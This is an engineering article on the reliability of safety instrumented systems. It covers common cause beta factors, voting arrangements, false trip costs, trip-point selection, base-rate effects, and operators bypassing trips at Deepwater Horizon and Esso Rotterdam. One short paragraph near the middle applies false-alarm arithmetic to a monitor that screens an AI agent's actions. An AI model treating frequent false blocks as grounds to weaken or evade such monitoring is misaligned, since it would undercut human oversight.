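The beta factor affects these results more than almost any other input, and engineers have little data on it. Summers wrote in 1999 that many users estimated it at 0.1 to 2% for well-designed systems, and suggested leaving it out of initial comparisons. IEC 61508 has a checklist of about 40 questions, on matters such as physical separation and training, that gives a value between 1 and 10% for sensors and valves. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association notes that such checklists rest mainly on engineering judgement, because there are few or no data to calibrate them against.

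The best field evidence comes from Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*. They went through some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who worked there. The beta factors they arrived at were two to four times those in the data handbook that the industry was using:

| Equipment | Beta factor in the handbook | Beta factor from field data |
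|---|---|---|
| Process sensors (level, pressure, temperature, flow) | 6% | 15% |
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Fire and gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |

With β at 15%, the PFDavg in the worked example rises from 0.00053 to 0.0014 for 1oo2 and from 0.00072 to 0.0015 for 2oo3, which moves both from the SIL 3 band to SIL 2. Both are still about six times better than a single channel, so redundancy is well worth having, but its benefit is much smaller than originally calculated.

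Beta factors estimated from field data are uncertain. Among 346 level sensors, Hauge and colleagues counted 54 dangerous undetected failures, of which 13 occurred in three common cause events. One event disabled nine sensors and the other two disabled two each. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24%. Treating each event as if it had disabled only two sensors gives 13%. A third method, which requires guessing how many sensors belong to each group, gives 18%. The records often didn't show whether the sensors that failed together served the same safety function, and if they didn't, the event did less harm than the estimate implies. For certain types of equipment, some installations had no common cause failures while others had very many.

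Almost all of this evidence concerns missed trips. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that the beta factor for false trips may differ because false trips have different causes. A stuck actuator can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close too early, whereas a loss of compressed air will close every fail-safe valve on that supply. The 5% for false trips in the worked example is therefore only a convenient assumption.

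### Sensors of different kinds

If identical sensors tend to fail together, one remedy is to use different kinds. A plant might measure a tank's level with both a radar gauge and a pressure sensor, so that a weakness in one technology doesn't affect the other. If this reduced β from 5% to 2%, the PFDavg of the 1oo2 arrangement would fall from 0.00053 to 0.00027, a much larger improvement than a third identical sensor would bring.

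How much diversity lowers β depends on the equipment. Hauge and colleagues consider it valuable for level sensors, because a method that works well at one liquid density or composition may fail at another. They expect less benefit for valves and pressure sensors, which work much the same way under different operating conditions. Diversity may also lead to more maintenance mistakes, because technicians work on each type of device less often. Different sensors can still fail together if they share a power supply or a technician.

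A second sensor of a different kind may also give more false signals. In a 1oo2 arrangement, the false trip rate is the sum of the two sensors' rates. If one gives five false signals per million hours and the other 20, the function will trip falsely about 0.22 times a year, compared with 0.088 for two sensors of the better kind. Requiring both to agree would avoid most of these trips, but the function would then miss a demand whenever either sensor had failed.

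Using diverse sensors also makes the calculation harder. Ye gives false trip formulas for channels with different failure rates, but the simplified ISA equations that Summers describes require every channel in a group to have the same failure rate and test interval. She recommends fault trees when channels differ.

### When one channel is known to be faulty

Voting changes as soon as one channel fails. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* explains that if one channel in a 2oo3 arrangement fails so that it permanently signals danger, one more signal is enough to trip the plant, so the remaining two channels work as 1oo2. If the failed channel can no longer signal danger, both remaining channels must signal it to trip the plant, so they work as 2oo2.

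The designer can program the logic solver to treat a channel that diagnostics have found faulty as a signal to trip or as a signal to keep running. The first option turns MooN into (M − 1)oo(N − 1), and the second turns it into Moo(N − 1). With 1oo2, the first option stops the plant at once. Summers reports that many users prefer to keep running on the remaining channel, as 1oo1, until someone starts the repair.

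In the worked example, the choice hardly matters if the repair takes a day, but it does if a spare part takes 30 days to arrive. If the two remaining sensors work as 1oo2, the chance of a false trip during those 30 days is about 1 in 140. If they work as 2oo2, a false trip is very unlikely, but the function will miss about 1 in 57 demands during that time, which raises its PFDavg for the whole year from 0.00072 to about 0.0021. 1oo2 is clearly safer here, and a 1 in 140 chance of a false trip will seem worth accepting unless a shutdown is extremely expensive.

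### Why the published methods disagree

Published methods for calculating false trip rates differ for both single and redundant channels. Lundteigen and Rausand compare the formulas in the NTNU textbook behind their slides, the Norwegian PDS method, and ISA's technical report TR84.00.02. All three sets of formulas are simplified and ignore independent failures that coincide in 2oo3 and 2oo4. The table below applies them to the worked example, except that each channel now also has two dangerous failures per million hours that its diagnostics detect, and β is 5% for these too.

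| Arrangement | NTNU textbook, false trips per year | PDS method, false trips per year | ISA report, false trips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.061 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
| 1oo2 | 0.086 | 0.088 | 0.126 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0031 | 0.0044 | 0.0031 |
| 2oo4 | 0.0031 | 0.0061 | 0.0031 |

Much of the disagreement is again about dangerous faults that diagnostics detect. The PDS method leaves these faults out. The ISA formula for 1oo2 assumes that a detected fault in either channel trips the plant. The NTNU formula assumes a trip only when detected faults leave too few working channels to protect the plant, which for 1oo2 means both have failed. Each assumption is correct for some plants, so an engineer should find out how the plant's logic solver treats detected faults before choosing a formula.

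The methods also treat common causes differently. In a 1oo2 arrangement, an event that makes both channels signal danger causes one trip. The NTNU formula multiplies the single-channel rate by 2 − β, because doubling it would count this trip twice. The PDS method ignores this small difference and multiplies by 2, while the ISA formula uses 2 + β. Summers explains that the committee took 1 − β as 1 in the report's missed-trip equations, which simplifies them and errs on the side of caution.

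The PDS method gives higher rates for 2oo3 and 2oo4 because it drops the assumption that a common cause always hits every channel. It defines β as the chance that, when one channel fails, another particular channel fails from the same cause. It then multiplies β by a factor for each arrangement, which is 1 for 1oo2, 0.5 for 1oo3 and 2 for 2oo3. The factor for 2oo3 follows from the one for 1oo3. Three channels form three pairs, and each pair fails together at a rate of β, measured as a multiple of one channel's failure rate, for a total of 3β. Events that hit all three channels occur at a rate of 0.5β and appear three times in this sum, so subtracting the two extra counts leaves 3β − 2 × 0.5β = 2β.

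When estimating missed trips, adjusting β for the voting arrangement can move a function across a SIL boundary. In the worked example, the ordinary beta model gives 2oo3 a PFDavg of 0.00072, within SIL 3. IEC 61508 recommends multiplying β by 1.5 for 2oo3, which raises the result to 0.00092. The PDS method's factor of 2 raises it to 0.0012, which is SIL 2. For 1oo3, the PDS method gives 0.00022, half the minimum under the ordinary model. An extra identical sensor may therefore reduce missed trips somewhat more than the ordinary model suggests, at least if any one of the three can trip the plant.

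Raising β for 2oo3 voting often has little effect on a complete safety function. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through a function with three pressure sensors in 2oo3 and two valves in 1oo2. Multiplying β by 1.5 for the parts with 2oo3 voting lowers the function's risk reduction factor from 777 to 717. The change is small because the valves account for most of the risk of a missed trip. Allowing for proof tests that miss some faults has a much larger effect, lowering the risk reduction factor to 295.

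Researchers are still correcting the formulas. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* reports weaknesses in the existing formulas for false trips and proposes replacements, and Qi and colleagues have since developed another set. *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020) found that the IEC 61508 formula for the hourly rate of dangerous failures in 2oo3 leaves out some terms and so gives too low a result.

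The methods agree closely enough, though, for choosing between arrangements. All three in the table put the false trip rate of 2oo3 at least 20 times below that of 1oo2, and their results differ by a factor of two at most. Handbook and field values of β often differ by more than that. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2010) advise readers of the PDS handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, to use such results for comparing designs and following trends, not as true values.

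## What does a false shutdown cost, and where should the balance be struck?

Engineers can use voting calculations to estimate how often each error will occur, but not to decide which mix of errors to accept. In the worked example, 2oo3 has about one-fortieth as many false trips as 1oo2 but misses about a third more demands. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of each error. A false trip loses production, and stopping and restarting the plant can itself cause an accident.

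### Lost production

*Avoiding the Dreaded Shutdown* (2018), a brief from the American engineering firm Burns & McDonnell, warns that an unnecessary shutdown of a refinery or chemical plant can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Small sites lose much less. In *Applying Process Safety Experiences and Lessons Learnt* (2021), Ansari, Moonis and Sheikh give the example of a typical oil facility, producing 5,000 barrels a day, where a faulty level sensor stops the whole plant. It takes 15 minutes to stop the plant, 30 minutes to decide to restart it, and another two and a half hours to reset the valves and start the pumps and compressors. The paper counts this as a three-hour outage, which delays 625 barrels, worth $37,500 at $60 a barrel. A shutdown that also releases the pressure from the plant takes five hours.

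The company can still sell the delayed oil later, so Ansari and colleagues count only 25% or 75% of its value as lost. If the sensor fails in this way once in ten years, the loss is $938 or $2,813 a year. Adding sensors for 2oo3 voting would cost $8,000, or $800 a year over ten years, which is worthwhile even if the loss is only $938 a year.

A false trip at a larger plant can cost ten times as much. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a handbook page for a commercial software package, gives the example of a plant that loses $100,000 an hour and is down for four hours after a false trip. A pressure sensor that causes one false trip in 100 years costs this plant $4,000 a year. Adding a second sensor in 2oo2, with a beta factor of 4%, would reduce this to $160, though the handbook gives $1,600 because of a misplaced decimal point. Cenosco adds that such calculations rarely include safety,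 because a false trip puts the process into a safe state. This omission is questionable, because restarting the plant carries its own risks.

### The danger of stopping and restarting

Insurers have the most useful data on this danger. Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, studied 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, each of which cost more than $50 million. In 47 of them, the plant was in some transient condition:

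| What was happening | Losses |
|---|---|
| Start-up | 19 |
| Switching from one piece of equipment to another | 9 |
| Other non-routine activity | 2 |
| Failure of power, steam or cooling water | 6 |
| Equipment trip | 2 |
| Blockage, operation outside safe limits, or another abnormal situation | 9 |

None of the 100 losses occurred during a planned shutdown.

Lundteigen and Rausand note that stopping and restarting also strains equipment. In eight of the start-up losses, a pipe, vessel or seal failed because the changing conditions exposed a weakness that nobody had noticed during steady operation.

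Older figures support this. Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article by two ExxonMobil engineers, estimates that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operation but has more than half of its process safety incidents then. If so, incidents are at least nine times as frequent per hour in transient operation as in normal operation. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) repeats the 50% figure and adds that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation.

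These numbers come from fewer independent sources than they seem to. The 50% figure goes back to an analysis of incidents published in 1998, and the factor of five to insurance data from 1992. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) takes its percentages from a 2016 analysis whose figures match those of Jarvis and Goddard.

None of the data separates restarts after a false trip from other start-ups. Many start-up accidents follow long outages for maintenance or rebuilding, when equipment is new or valves are in the wrong position. For example, the 2008 explosion at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia, which killed two people, followed a long outage in which the company replaced a vessel and upgraded the control system. A restart a few hours after a false trip avoids some of these problems, but it begins from a state that nobody planned. The evidence supports treating each false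 trip as a safety risk, but it doesn't establish an accident rate per restart.

A stopped plant may not be safe. CSB describes a distillation column in Mississippi that exploded in 2002, five weeks after its operators shut it down. They had left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside, and steam leaking through closed valves slowly heated it until it decomposed. CSB also investigated a refinery where a storm cut the power while a drum in the coking unit was filling with tarry oil. Power came back after two hours, and steam ten hours later. By then, oil was solidifying in the pipe to the drum, and the operators could not inject steam by the normal route. This was a power failure, not a trip, but a false trip could stop a process at an equally awkward point.

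Reducing false trips also gives operators less practice at restarting the plant. Clarke points out that, with better controls and longer runs between maintenance shutdowns, an operator may work for years without experiencing an emergency or a restart. Clarke recommends annual tests on emergency and restart procedures, ideally with a simulator, which is surely a better way to practise than a real false trip.

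### When the trip itself creates the hazard

A false trip can create a hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve closing falsely on the outlet of a separator, a vessel that divides the fluid from oil wells into oil, gas and water. Fluid keeps entering the vessel and can't leave.

Ansari and colleagues trace a similar sequence through a plant with two separators in a row:

1. A faulty sensor wrongly signals a high liquid level in a vessel that receives gas from the second separator, and the trip closes that vessel's inlet valve.
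2. The compressors downstream get no gas and shut down.
3. Gas builds up in the second separator, because the valve that should release it to the flare is too small for the full flow.
4. A high-pressure trip closes the outlet of the first separator.
5. Liquid builds up in the first separator until a high-level trip closes the plant's inlet.

The false trip has caused two real demands, and each of the later trips could fail. If the faulty sensor trips the plant once in ten years and the high-pressure trip fails in 1% of demands, the second separator will depend on its relief valve about once in 1,000 years. A calculation that treats the first trip as harmless omits this risk.

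An accident at a Valero refinery shows how dangerous closing an outlet valve can be. People were closing the valve by hand. CSB reports that it was rated for 275 psi, but closing it exposed it to about 2,100 psi from a vessel upstream. The valve failed when it was about 90% closed, and the escaping hydrogen and hydrocarbon vapour exploded. An automatic command to close the valve would have created the same pressure.

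Sometimes the best remedy is to remove the trip. In another of Ansari and colleagues' examples, a trip closes the valve between the two separators when the liquid level in the first is low. This normally stops high-pressure gas from rushing into the second vessel once the liquid has drained from the first. Here, the second vessel can withstand the first one's full operating pressure, so they recommend replacing the trip with an alarm. For less obvious cases, they advise engineers to assess the risk as if the trip did not exist and compare that risk with the maximum the company tolerates.

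### A required maximum without a method

Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511 requires the safety requirements specification, the document that sets out what the system must do, to state a maximum false trip rate for each safety function. Ye finds that engineers often overlook this requirement because they associate false trips with "safe" failures and concentrate on the SIL. The standard gives no method for choosing the maximum.

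Spurious trip levels (STLs), one proposal for filling the gap, are a scale like the SIL but for false trips. STL 1 requires a false trip probability below 0.1, STL 2 below 0.01, STL 3 below 0.001, and so on, with no highest level. A company chooses the level according to how much a false trip would cost. One example scale assigns STL 1 to a cost of €100,000 to €500,000, STL 3 to €1 million to €5 million, and STL 6 to €20 million to €50 million. Neither IEC 61508 nor IEC 61511 defines these levels.

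If the probability refers to one year, 1oo1 and 1oo2 in the worked example reach STL 1, while 2oo2 and 2oo3 reach STL 2. None reaches STL 3, and adding more identical sensors wouldn't change that, because common causes alone produce about 0.0022 false trips a year.

The example scale is also oddly strict about expensive trips. STL 1 allows an expected loss of up to 0.1 × €500,000, or €50,000 a year, while STL 6 allows at most 0.000001 × €50 million, or €50 a year. A company could correct this by choosing different bands, but an engineer still couldn't use an STL to decide how to weigh false trips against missed ones, because it takes no account of missed trips.

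### Adding up both errors

A more direct approach is to estimate what both errors cost in an average year:

expected cost per year = STR × cost of a false trip + demands per year × PFDavg × cost of an accident

Suppose a demand occurs once in ten years, a false trip costs $1 million, and an accident costs $100 million. The yearly costs below use the false trip rates and failure probabilities from the voting example.

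| Arrangement | False trips | Missed trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | $43,800 | $87,600 | $131,400 |
| 1oo2 | $87,600 | $5,300 | $92,900 |
| 2oo2 | $2,200 | $175,200 | $177,400 |
| 2oo3 | $2,200 | $7,200 | $9,400 |

These costs are illustrative, and real accidents can cost more. CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) describes a furnace fire in California in November 2023 that caused about $350 million in property damage and stopped the unit for about a year. A worker beside the furnace suffered third-degree burns to more than 80% of his body.

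The Martinez furnace had a low-flow trip, but a valve that should have been closed let liquid bypass the furnace after passing the trip's flow meter. The meter kept showing enough flow while the tubes reached 932°C, against a design limit of 604°C. Voting between several sensors at that point wouldn't have helped, and PFDavg doesn't include such mistakes, so the second term of the formula is probably too low. Staff could also have shut the furnace down from the control room, but they kept trying to correct the temperature. Clarke argues that a company should not penalise operators for shutting down a unit when they are unsure what is happening. An operator's false shutdown costs money too, but the same weighing of costs may well favour accepting it.

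In the example, 2oo3 is by far the cheapest arrangement. It would remain cheaper than 1oo2 unless an accident cost more than about 4,600 times as much as a false trip, or $4.6 billion if a false trip cost $1 million. If a false trip cost only $37,500, as at the small oil facility, the threshold would be about $170 million, and counting the cost of the third sensor would lower it further. The choice between 1oo2 and 2oo3 therefore depends heavily on the plant. Control Global's *Safety excellence cuts costs, boosts profits at Petronas* describes a study at one of the Malaysian company's plants, which found that 1oo2 sensors gave poor availability and 2oo3 did better, but the plant used 1oo2 where it met the safety requirements.

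Restart risk can make 2oo3 the safer choice as well as the cheaper one. Suppose some fraction of restarts lead to an accident as serious as the one the trip is meant to prevent. The 1oo2 arrangement misses about 0.000053 demands and causes 0.088 false trips a year. If more than about one restart in 1,650 ended in such an accident, its false trips would cause more accidents than its missed demands. Counting both kinds of accident, 2oo3 becomes safer than 1oo2 once the fraction exceeds one in 4,600. Nobody seems to have measured this fraction well enough to show which side of these thresholds a typical plant is on.

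The same trade-off applies when diagnostics find a dangerous fault. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) let a plant either bring the process to a safe state or repair the fault within a set time while the process kept running. If a low-demand function had no spare channel, the plant had to make up for all the lost protection with other measures during the repair. If a continuous function had no spare channel, the plant had to bring the process to a safe state.

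### Why the tolerable limit still applies

Minimising the expected cost can lead to an unacceptable design. Suppose an accident costs only $10 million and the plant can afford no more than two sensors. The expected cost is then about $53,000 a year for 1oo1, $88,000 for 1oo2 and $20,000 for 2oo2, so 2oo2 is the cheapest. But if the function protects the petrol tank, it is allowed to fail in at most 0.00456 of demands. 2oo2 fails in 0.0175, nearly four times as many, so the engineer has to reject it however much money it saves.

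One reason for such a limit is that the company pays for false trips, while workers and neighbours face much of the danger from missed ones. Without a limit, a company could justify almost any danger to them if production were valuable enough. The total also depends on a disputable figure for the cost of a death. Engineers should therefore discard designs that exceed the tolerable limit before comparing the cost of the rest. Cenosco similarly tells its users to check that a design with fewer false trips still meets the required PFDavg.

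Meeting the limit may not be enough either. Ansari and colleagues report that, under British HSE guidance, a measure that protects lives can be worth adopting even if it costs up to ten times its calculated benefit. They use a factor of two for purely financial losses.

### Choosing the trip point and the delay

Voting is only one way to change the balance between the errors. An engineer can also change the trip point, filter the measurement or add a delay.

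Suppose a furnace's flow meter gives one reading per second. The normal flow is 100 units, and random noise makes the readings vary with a standard deviation of 5. A trip point of 80 is four standard deviations below normal. If the noise is normally distributed and the readings are independent, about one reading in 32,000 falls below 80 by chance, which would cause about 1,000 false trips a year.

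Lowering the trip point to 70 would reduce this to one false trip in about 32 years. However, if the flow were falling by two units per second, the trip would come about five seconds later. If the flow settled at 85, the trip would take about 12 minutes on average, instead of about six seconds. Another option is to keep the trip point at 80 but require three low readings in a row, which would delay the trip by two seconds. On the same assumptions, noise would then cause a false trip only about once in a million years. Real noise would cause false trips more often, because a bubble or a pressure wave can lower several successive readings. Smoothing the readings with a filter also delays the trip. With a typical filter that has a time constant of five seconds, the smoothed reading lags about five seconds behind a steadily falling flow.

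How long a plant can delay a trip depends on how soon harm would occur. Gould (2025), in *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (PTQ, *Revamps 2025 Issue*), describes an example from a British refinery. Water sprays cool the steam to 230°C before it enters older pipes with a design limit of 280°C. If the sprays fail, a trip closes a large steam valve. The loss of steam from a false or premature trip could set off a series of shutdowns elsewhere in the refinery.

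The steam heats up much faster than the pipe wall. Gould simulated a partial failure, in which one of two water supplies stops, and a total failure:

| | Partial failure | Total failure |
|---|---|---|
| Steam reaches 280°C | 44 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Steam reaches 400°C | never (levels off at 393°C) | 3 min 47 s |
| Pipe wall reaches 280°C | 6 min 56 s | 5 min 6 s |

In a partial failure, an immediate trip at 280°C would act after 44 seconds, even though the ordinary controls might have recovered by increasing the other water supply. Gould therefore proposes a five-minute delay at 280°C. If the steam is still too hot after that, the trip has 1 minute 12 seconds to close the valve before the pipe wall reaches its limit. He estimates that closing it takes 15 to 60 seconds, based on response times given in PTQ for sensors, logic solvers and valves.

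The delayed trip alone would act too late in a total failure. Its timer would start after 6 seconds and run out at 5 minutes 6 seconds, just as the pipe wall reached its limit. The design adds a second trip point at 400°C with no delay, which leaves 1 minute 19 seconds to close the valve. This trip point is also a compromise, because it has to be above 393°C so that a partial failure doesn't set it off, but raising it further would leave less time in a total failure.

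According to PTQ's account, the arrangement avoids unnecessary shutdowns without weakening the protection. That conclusion is reasonable if the simulation is accurate, but the margins are small. At the slowest estimated response, only 12 seconds remain after a partial failure. The simulation shows only that the plant can safely wait five minutes for the ordinary controls to recover, not that they will recover in that time.

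### When is a reading strong enough to justify a trip?

Signal detection theory, which studies how to make decisions from noisy evidence, gives a general rule for choosing a trip point. Let p be the probability that the hazard is present before anyone looks at the reading x. Let C_F be the cost of a false trip, and C_M the extra cost of missing a real hazard instead of tripping in time. Tripping is the cheaper choice when

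P(hazard given x) × C_M > P(no hazard given x) × C_F

Bayes' theorem relates these two probabilities to the reading:

P(hazard given x) / P(no hazard given x) = L(x) × p / (1 − p)

Here L(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the reading is when the hazard is present than when it is absent. Combining the two lines gives the rule: trip when

L(x) > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_F / C_M]

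The first bracket is the prior odds that there is no hazard. A trip therefore needs stronger evidence when the hazard is rare or a false trip is expensive, and weaker evidence is enough when an accident would be expensive.

Consider the flow meter again, with a single reading per decision. Normal readings average 100 and readings during a partial loss of flow average 85, both with a standard deviation of 5. The best trip point is then:

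| Hazard present in | Cost of missed trip / false trip | Required likelihood ratio | Trip below | Hazards missed | False alarms when there is no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 1 | 92.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 100 | 10 | 88.7 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 cases | 100 | 1,000 | 81.0 | 79% | 0.007% |

In the last row, the rule minimises the expected cost but misses most hazards. A tolerable limit would probably rule this out, and moving the trip point would only replace missed trips with false ones. To reduce both kinds of error, the plant would need a measurement that separates the two conditions more clearly, such as one from a less noisy meter or the average of several readings.

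Engineers can rarely apply the rule exactly, because they have few readings from real accidents and p may be little more than a guess. The rule also treats each reading as a separate decision, although a real trip can often wait for another reading. Engineers can still use it to check whether a proposed trip point is roughly consistent with the costs.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if the hazard is rare. Suppose it detects 99% of hazards, gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without one, and the hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases. Out of 100,000 cases:

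- 100 involve a real hazard, and the detector gives an alarm in 99 of them.
- 99,900 involve no hazard, and the detector gives an alarm in 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9%, are real. People often expect a figure close to 99% because they overlook how many more harmless cases there are, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect.

A high share of false alarms is not enough to show that the trip point is wrong, because it may still be right to trip on every alarm. If a missed hazard does 100 times as much harm as a false trip, acting on all the alarms causes 999 false trips but prevents as much harm as 9,900 false trips would do. Ignoring the alarms would do less harm only if a missed hazard were less than about ten times as harmful as a false trip.

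Requiring a second detector of the same quality to agree would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 91%, and the share of hazards missed only from 1% to 2%. This assumes the two detectors err independently. If 5% of their false alarms had a common cause, only about 62% of the alarms raised by both would be real.

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that checks every action of an AI agent, since harmful actions should be rare. With a 1% false alarm rate, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would face about ten false blocks daily. Frequent false alarms also make people stop trusting the system, an effect the formulas here leave out.

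## Why do operators bypass trips?

Engineers often say that after enough false trips, operators stop trusting the trip and bypass it. If they are right, false trips cause missed trips as well as lost production, and a design that trips too readily may protect people less well than its PFDavg suggests.

Bypassing trips removes a great deal of protection, but false trips may not be the main reason operators do it. In most of the accidents below, people disabled a trip that was working correctly, because it was stopping them from doing something they wanted to do.

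### How much protection a bypass removes

The usual calculation of PFDavg assumes that the safety function is always switched on. Suppose instead that it is in bypass for a fraction b of the time, that nothing replaces it meanwhile, and that a demand is equally likely at any moment. The function then misses every demand that arrives during a bypass and its usual share of the others:

effective PFDavg = (1 − b) × PFDavg + b

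A function with a PFDavg of 0.0007, close to the 2oo3 arrangement in the worked example, meets SIL 3. If it is in bypass 1% of the time, its effective PFDavg is 0.99 × 0.0007 + 0.01, or about 0.011, which reduces its protection to SIL 1.

| Time in bypass per year | Effective PFDavg | SIL band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0007 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 0.0008 | 3 |
| 8.8 hours (0.1%) | 0.0017 | 2 |
| 88 hours (1%) | 0.011 | 1 |
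| 876 hours (10%) | 0.10 | Just outside SIL 1 |

The 2oo3 function drops out of SIL 3 after 2.6 hours of bypass a year. Bypassing also removes most of the benefit of extra channels. A single channel with a PFDavg of 0.0088 misses about 12 times as many demands as the 2oo3 function if neither is ever bypassed, but less than twice as many if both are bypassed 1% of the time.

These figures are probably too favourable, because people tend to bypass trips when the plant is starting up or in trouble, which is also when demands are most likely. If demands were nine times as frequent during the bypassed 1% of the year, in line with the ExxonMobil engineers' estimate for incidents in transient operation, about 8% of all demands would occur while the trip was bypassed, and the effective PFDavg would be 0.084.

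### What people disabled, and why

The Center for Chemical Process Safety lists these reasons for deliberately defeating an interlock: maintenance, troubleshooting, tuning a process, higher production, an intermittent fault, and convenience. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) repeats the list. Of these reasons, only an intermittent fault clearly involves false trips. The list doesn't include how common each reason is, but five accidents show how different the reasons can be.

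| Accident | What people disabled | Reason | Was it giving false signals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Audible alarms from some fire and gas detectors | To let the crew sleep | Yes, according to a technician |
| Esso Rotterdam, 2017 | Low-flow trip on a furnace | To restart the furnace | No, but the operators thought its flow meters were faulty |
| Bayer CropScience, 2008 | Minimum-temperature interlock on a feed valve | The heater could not reach the required temperature | No |
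| Chevron Cape Town, 2018 | Low-pressure trip on a feed pump | To keep the unit running | No |
| Kuraray, 2018 | High-pressure interlock on a reactor | Troubleshooting, after which nobody restored it | Investigators report no false trip |

### Deepwater Horizon: alarms that woke the crew

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas escaped from the well below the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told federal investigators that July that the fire and gas alarm system had been in "inhibited" mode for about a year. In this mode, the control panel shows a detector's signal but the general alarm doesn't sound. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says*, Williams had been told that the rig's managers did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. He said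 he had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010) adds that Williams was suing Transocean, the rig's owner and his former employer.

Transocean replied that the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms had all been tested, were in good condition and were not bypassed, and that someone on the bridge monitored them and sounded the general alarm when necessary. The company defended this arrangement by saying that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe. It also released an inspection report from a week before the disaster that listed the detection systems as in good condition.

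Both accounts say that false alarms were the reason a detector signal did not automatically wake the whole crew. They disagree about whether this was a dangerous shortcut or a sensible precaution.

The official investigation supports parts of each account. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) relied on Williams's testimony that crews routinely inhibited a number of detectors, and it criticised Transocean for allowing this. But it found that the general alarm was manual by design, so someone in a control room had to sound it whichever detector had found gas. An audit for BP in September 2009 undermines Transocean's claim that everything worked, because it found two flammable gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. In the drillers' cabin, the fire and gas panel had so many active faults and overrides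 that the system was inoperable there, and the drillers on duty didn't know.

The inhibited alarms do not explain the explosion well, because the warnings reached the bridge anyway. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the maritime news site gCaptain, makes this point in defence of inhibiting alarms, and cites smoke in the welding shop and shower steam in the cabins as ordinary sources of false alarms. Several gas alarms went off during the blowout, but nobody shut down the engines, which could ignite the gas. The Coast Guard found that the crew had neither training nor a procedure for when to do so, and concluded that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion near the engine rooms.

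Concern about the consequences of a shutdown had already influenced the rig's design. The National Academies' *Mobile Offshore Drilling Units* (2012) reports that 13 of the rig's 27 combustible gas detectors started an automatic response, such as cutting the power to the affected area. The detectors at the engine room air intakes only gave an alarm. The rig used its engines to hold its position above the well, and losing them could have forced the crew to disconnect from the well. The design therefore required a person to confirm the alarm before stopping an engine. This avoided false shutdowns but left the rig with no automatic protection when the person did not act.

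Williams also described a real bypass, of a system meant to automatically cut the electrical power if the ventilation that kept gas out of an enclosed area failed. He testified that when he switched it back on, a supervisor told him that it had been in bypass for five years and that the whole fleet ran that way. The Coast Guard repeats this account, though the Los Angeles Times describes the device as a valve that cuts off gas. Neither gives a reason for the bypass, so it can't count as evidence about false trips.

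### Esso Rotterdam: a correct trip that looked false

The Dutch furnace fire of August 2017 happened at Esso's refinery in Rotterdam, where operators had two ways to bypass the low-flow trip during start-up. AIChE reports that several years earlier the company had recognised the danger of leaving the trip bypassed and had programmed timers that restored it after five minutes of low flow. But it did not remove the older switches beside the furnaces, which had no timer. Operators thought five minutes was too short, so they kept using the old switches and skipped the company's procedure for authorising a bypass. After the fire, the refinery's technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was long enough.

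Operators had this habit because they wanted more time to establish flow. The trips were not false, since flow really was low. On the night of the fire, though, the operators also seem to have believed the trip was wrong.

The trouble began at about 19:30 with a short circuit in a compressor's power cable. According to Human Factors Engineering's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics?* (2019), a commentary by two ergonomics consultants, events then unfolded as follows:

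1. The short circuit caused a dip in voltage, which stopped a fan in the boiler that recovered heat from the furnaces' exhaust gas. Dampers opened automatically and sent the gas straight up the stack.
2. The operators could not find the cause and closed the dampers at 19:46. The pressure of the exhaust gas rose, and all six furnaces tripped.
3. The operators decided to restart the furnaces at once so that the whole unit would not have to shut down.
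4. At 20:25, the pump feeding one of the restarted furnaces stopped because it had overheated, and the low-flow trip shut that furnace down. The spare pump was out for maintenance, but the control room operator did not know this.
5. At 20:29, the crew bypassed the trip at the local panel. A minute later the burners were running again, with no liquid moving through the tubes.
6. At 21:22, someone detected the fire.

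*Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022) puts the pump failure 20 minutes earlier but otherwise gives a similar sequence. A five-minute timer started at 20:29 would have cut off the fuel again more than 45 minutes before the fire.

ExxonMobil's own investigation found that the operators had assumed the flow meters were faulty, which may be why they did not look for the real cause of the trip. The consultants ask whether the low-flow alarm had sounded falsely in the preceding weeks, but the answer is not in the public reports. If it had, the Esso case would be good evidence that false trips cause bypassing.

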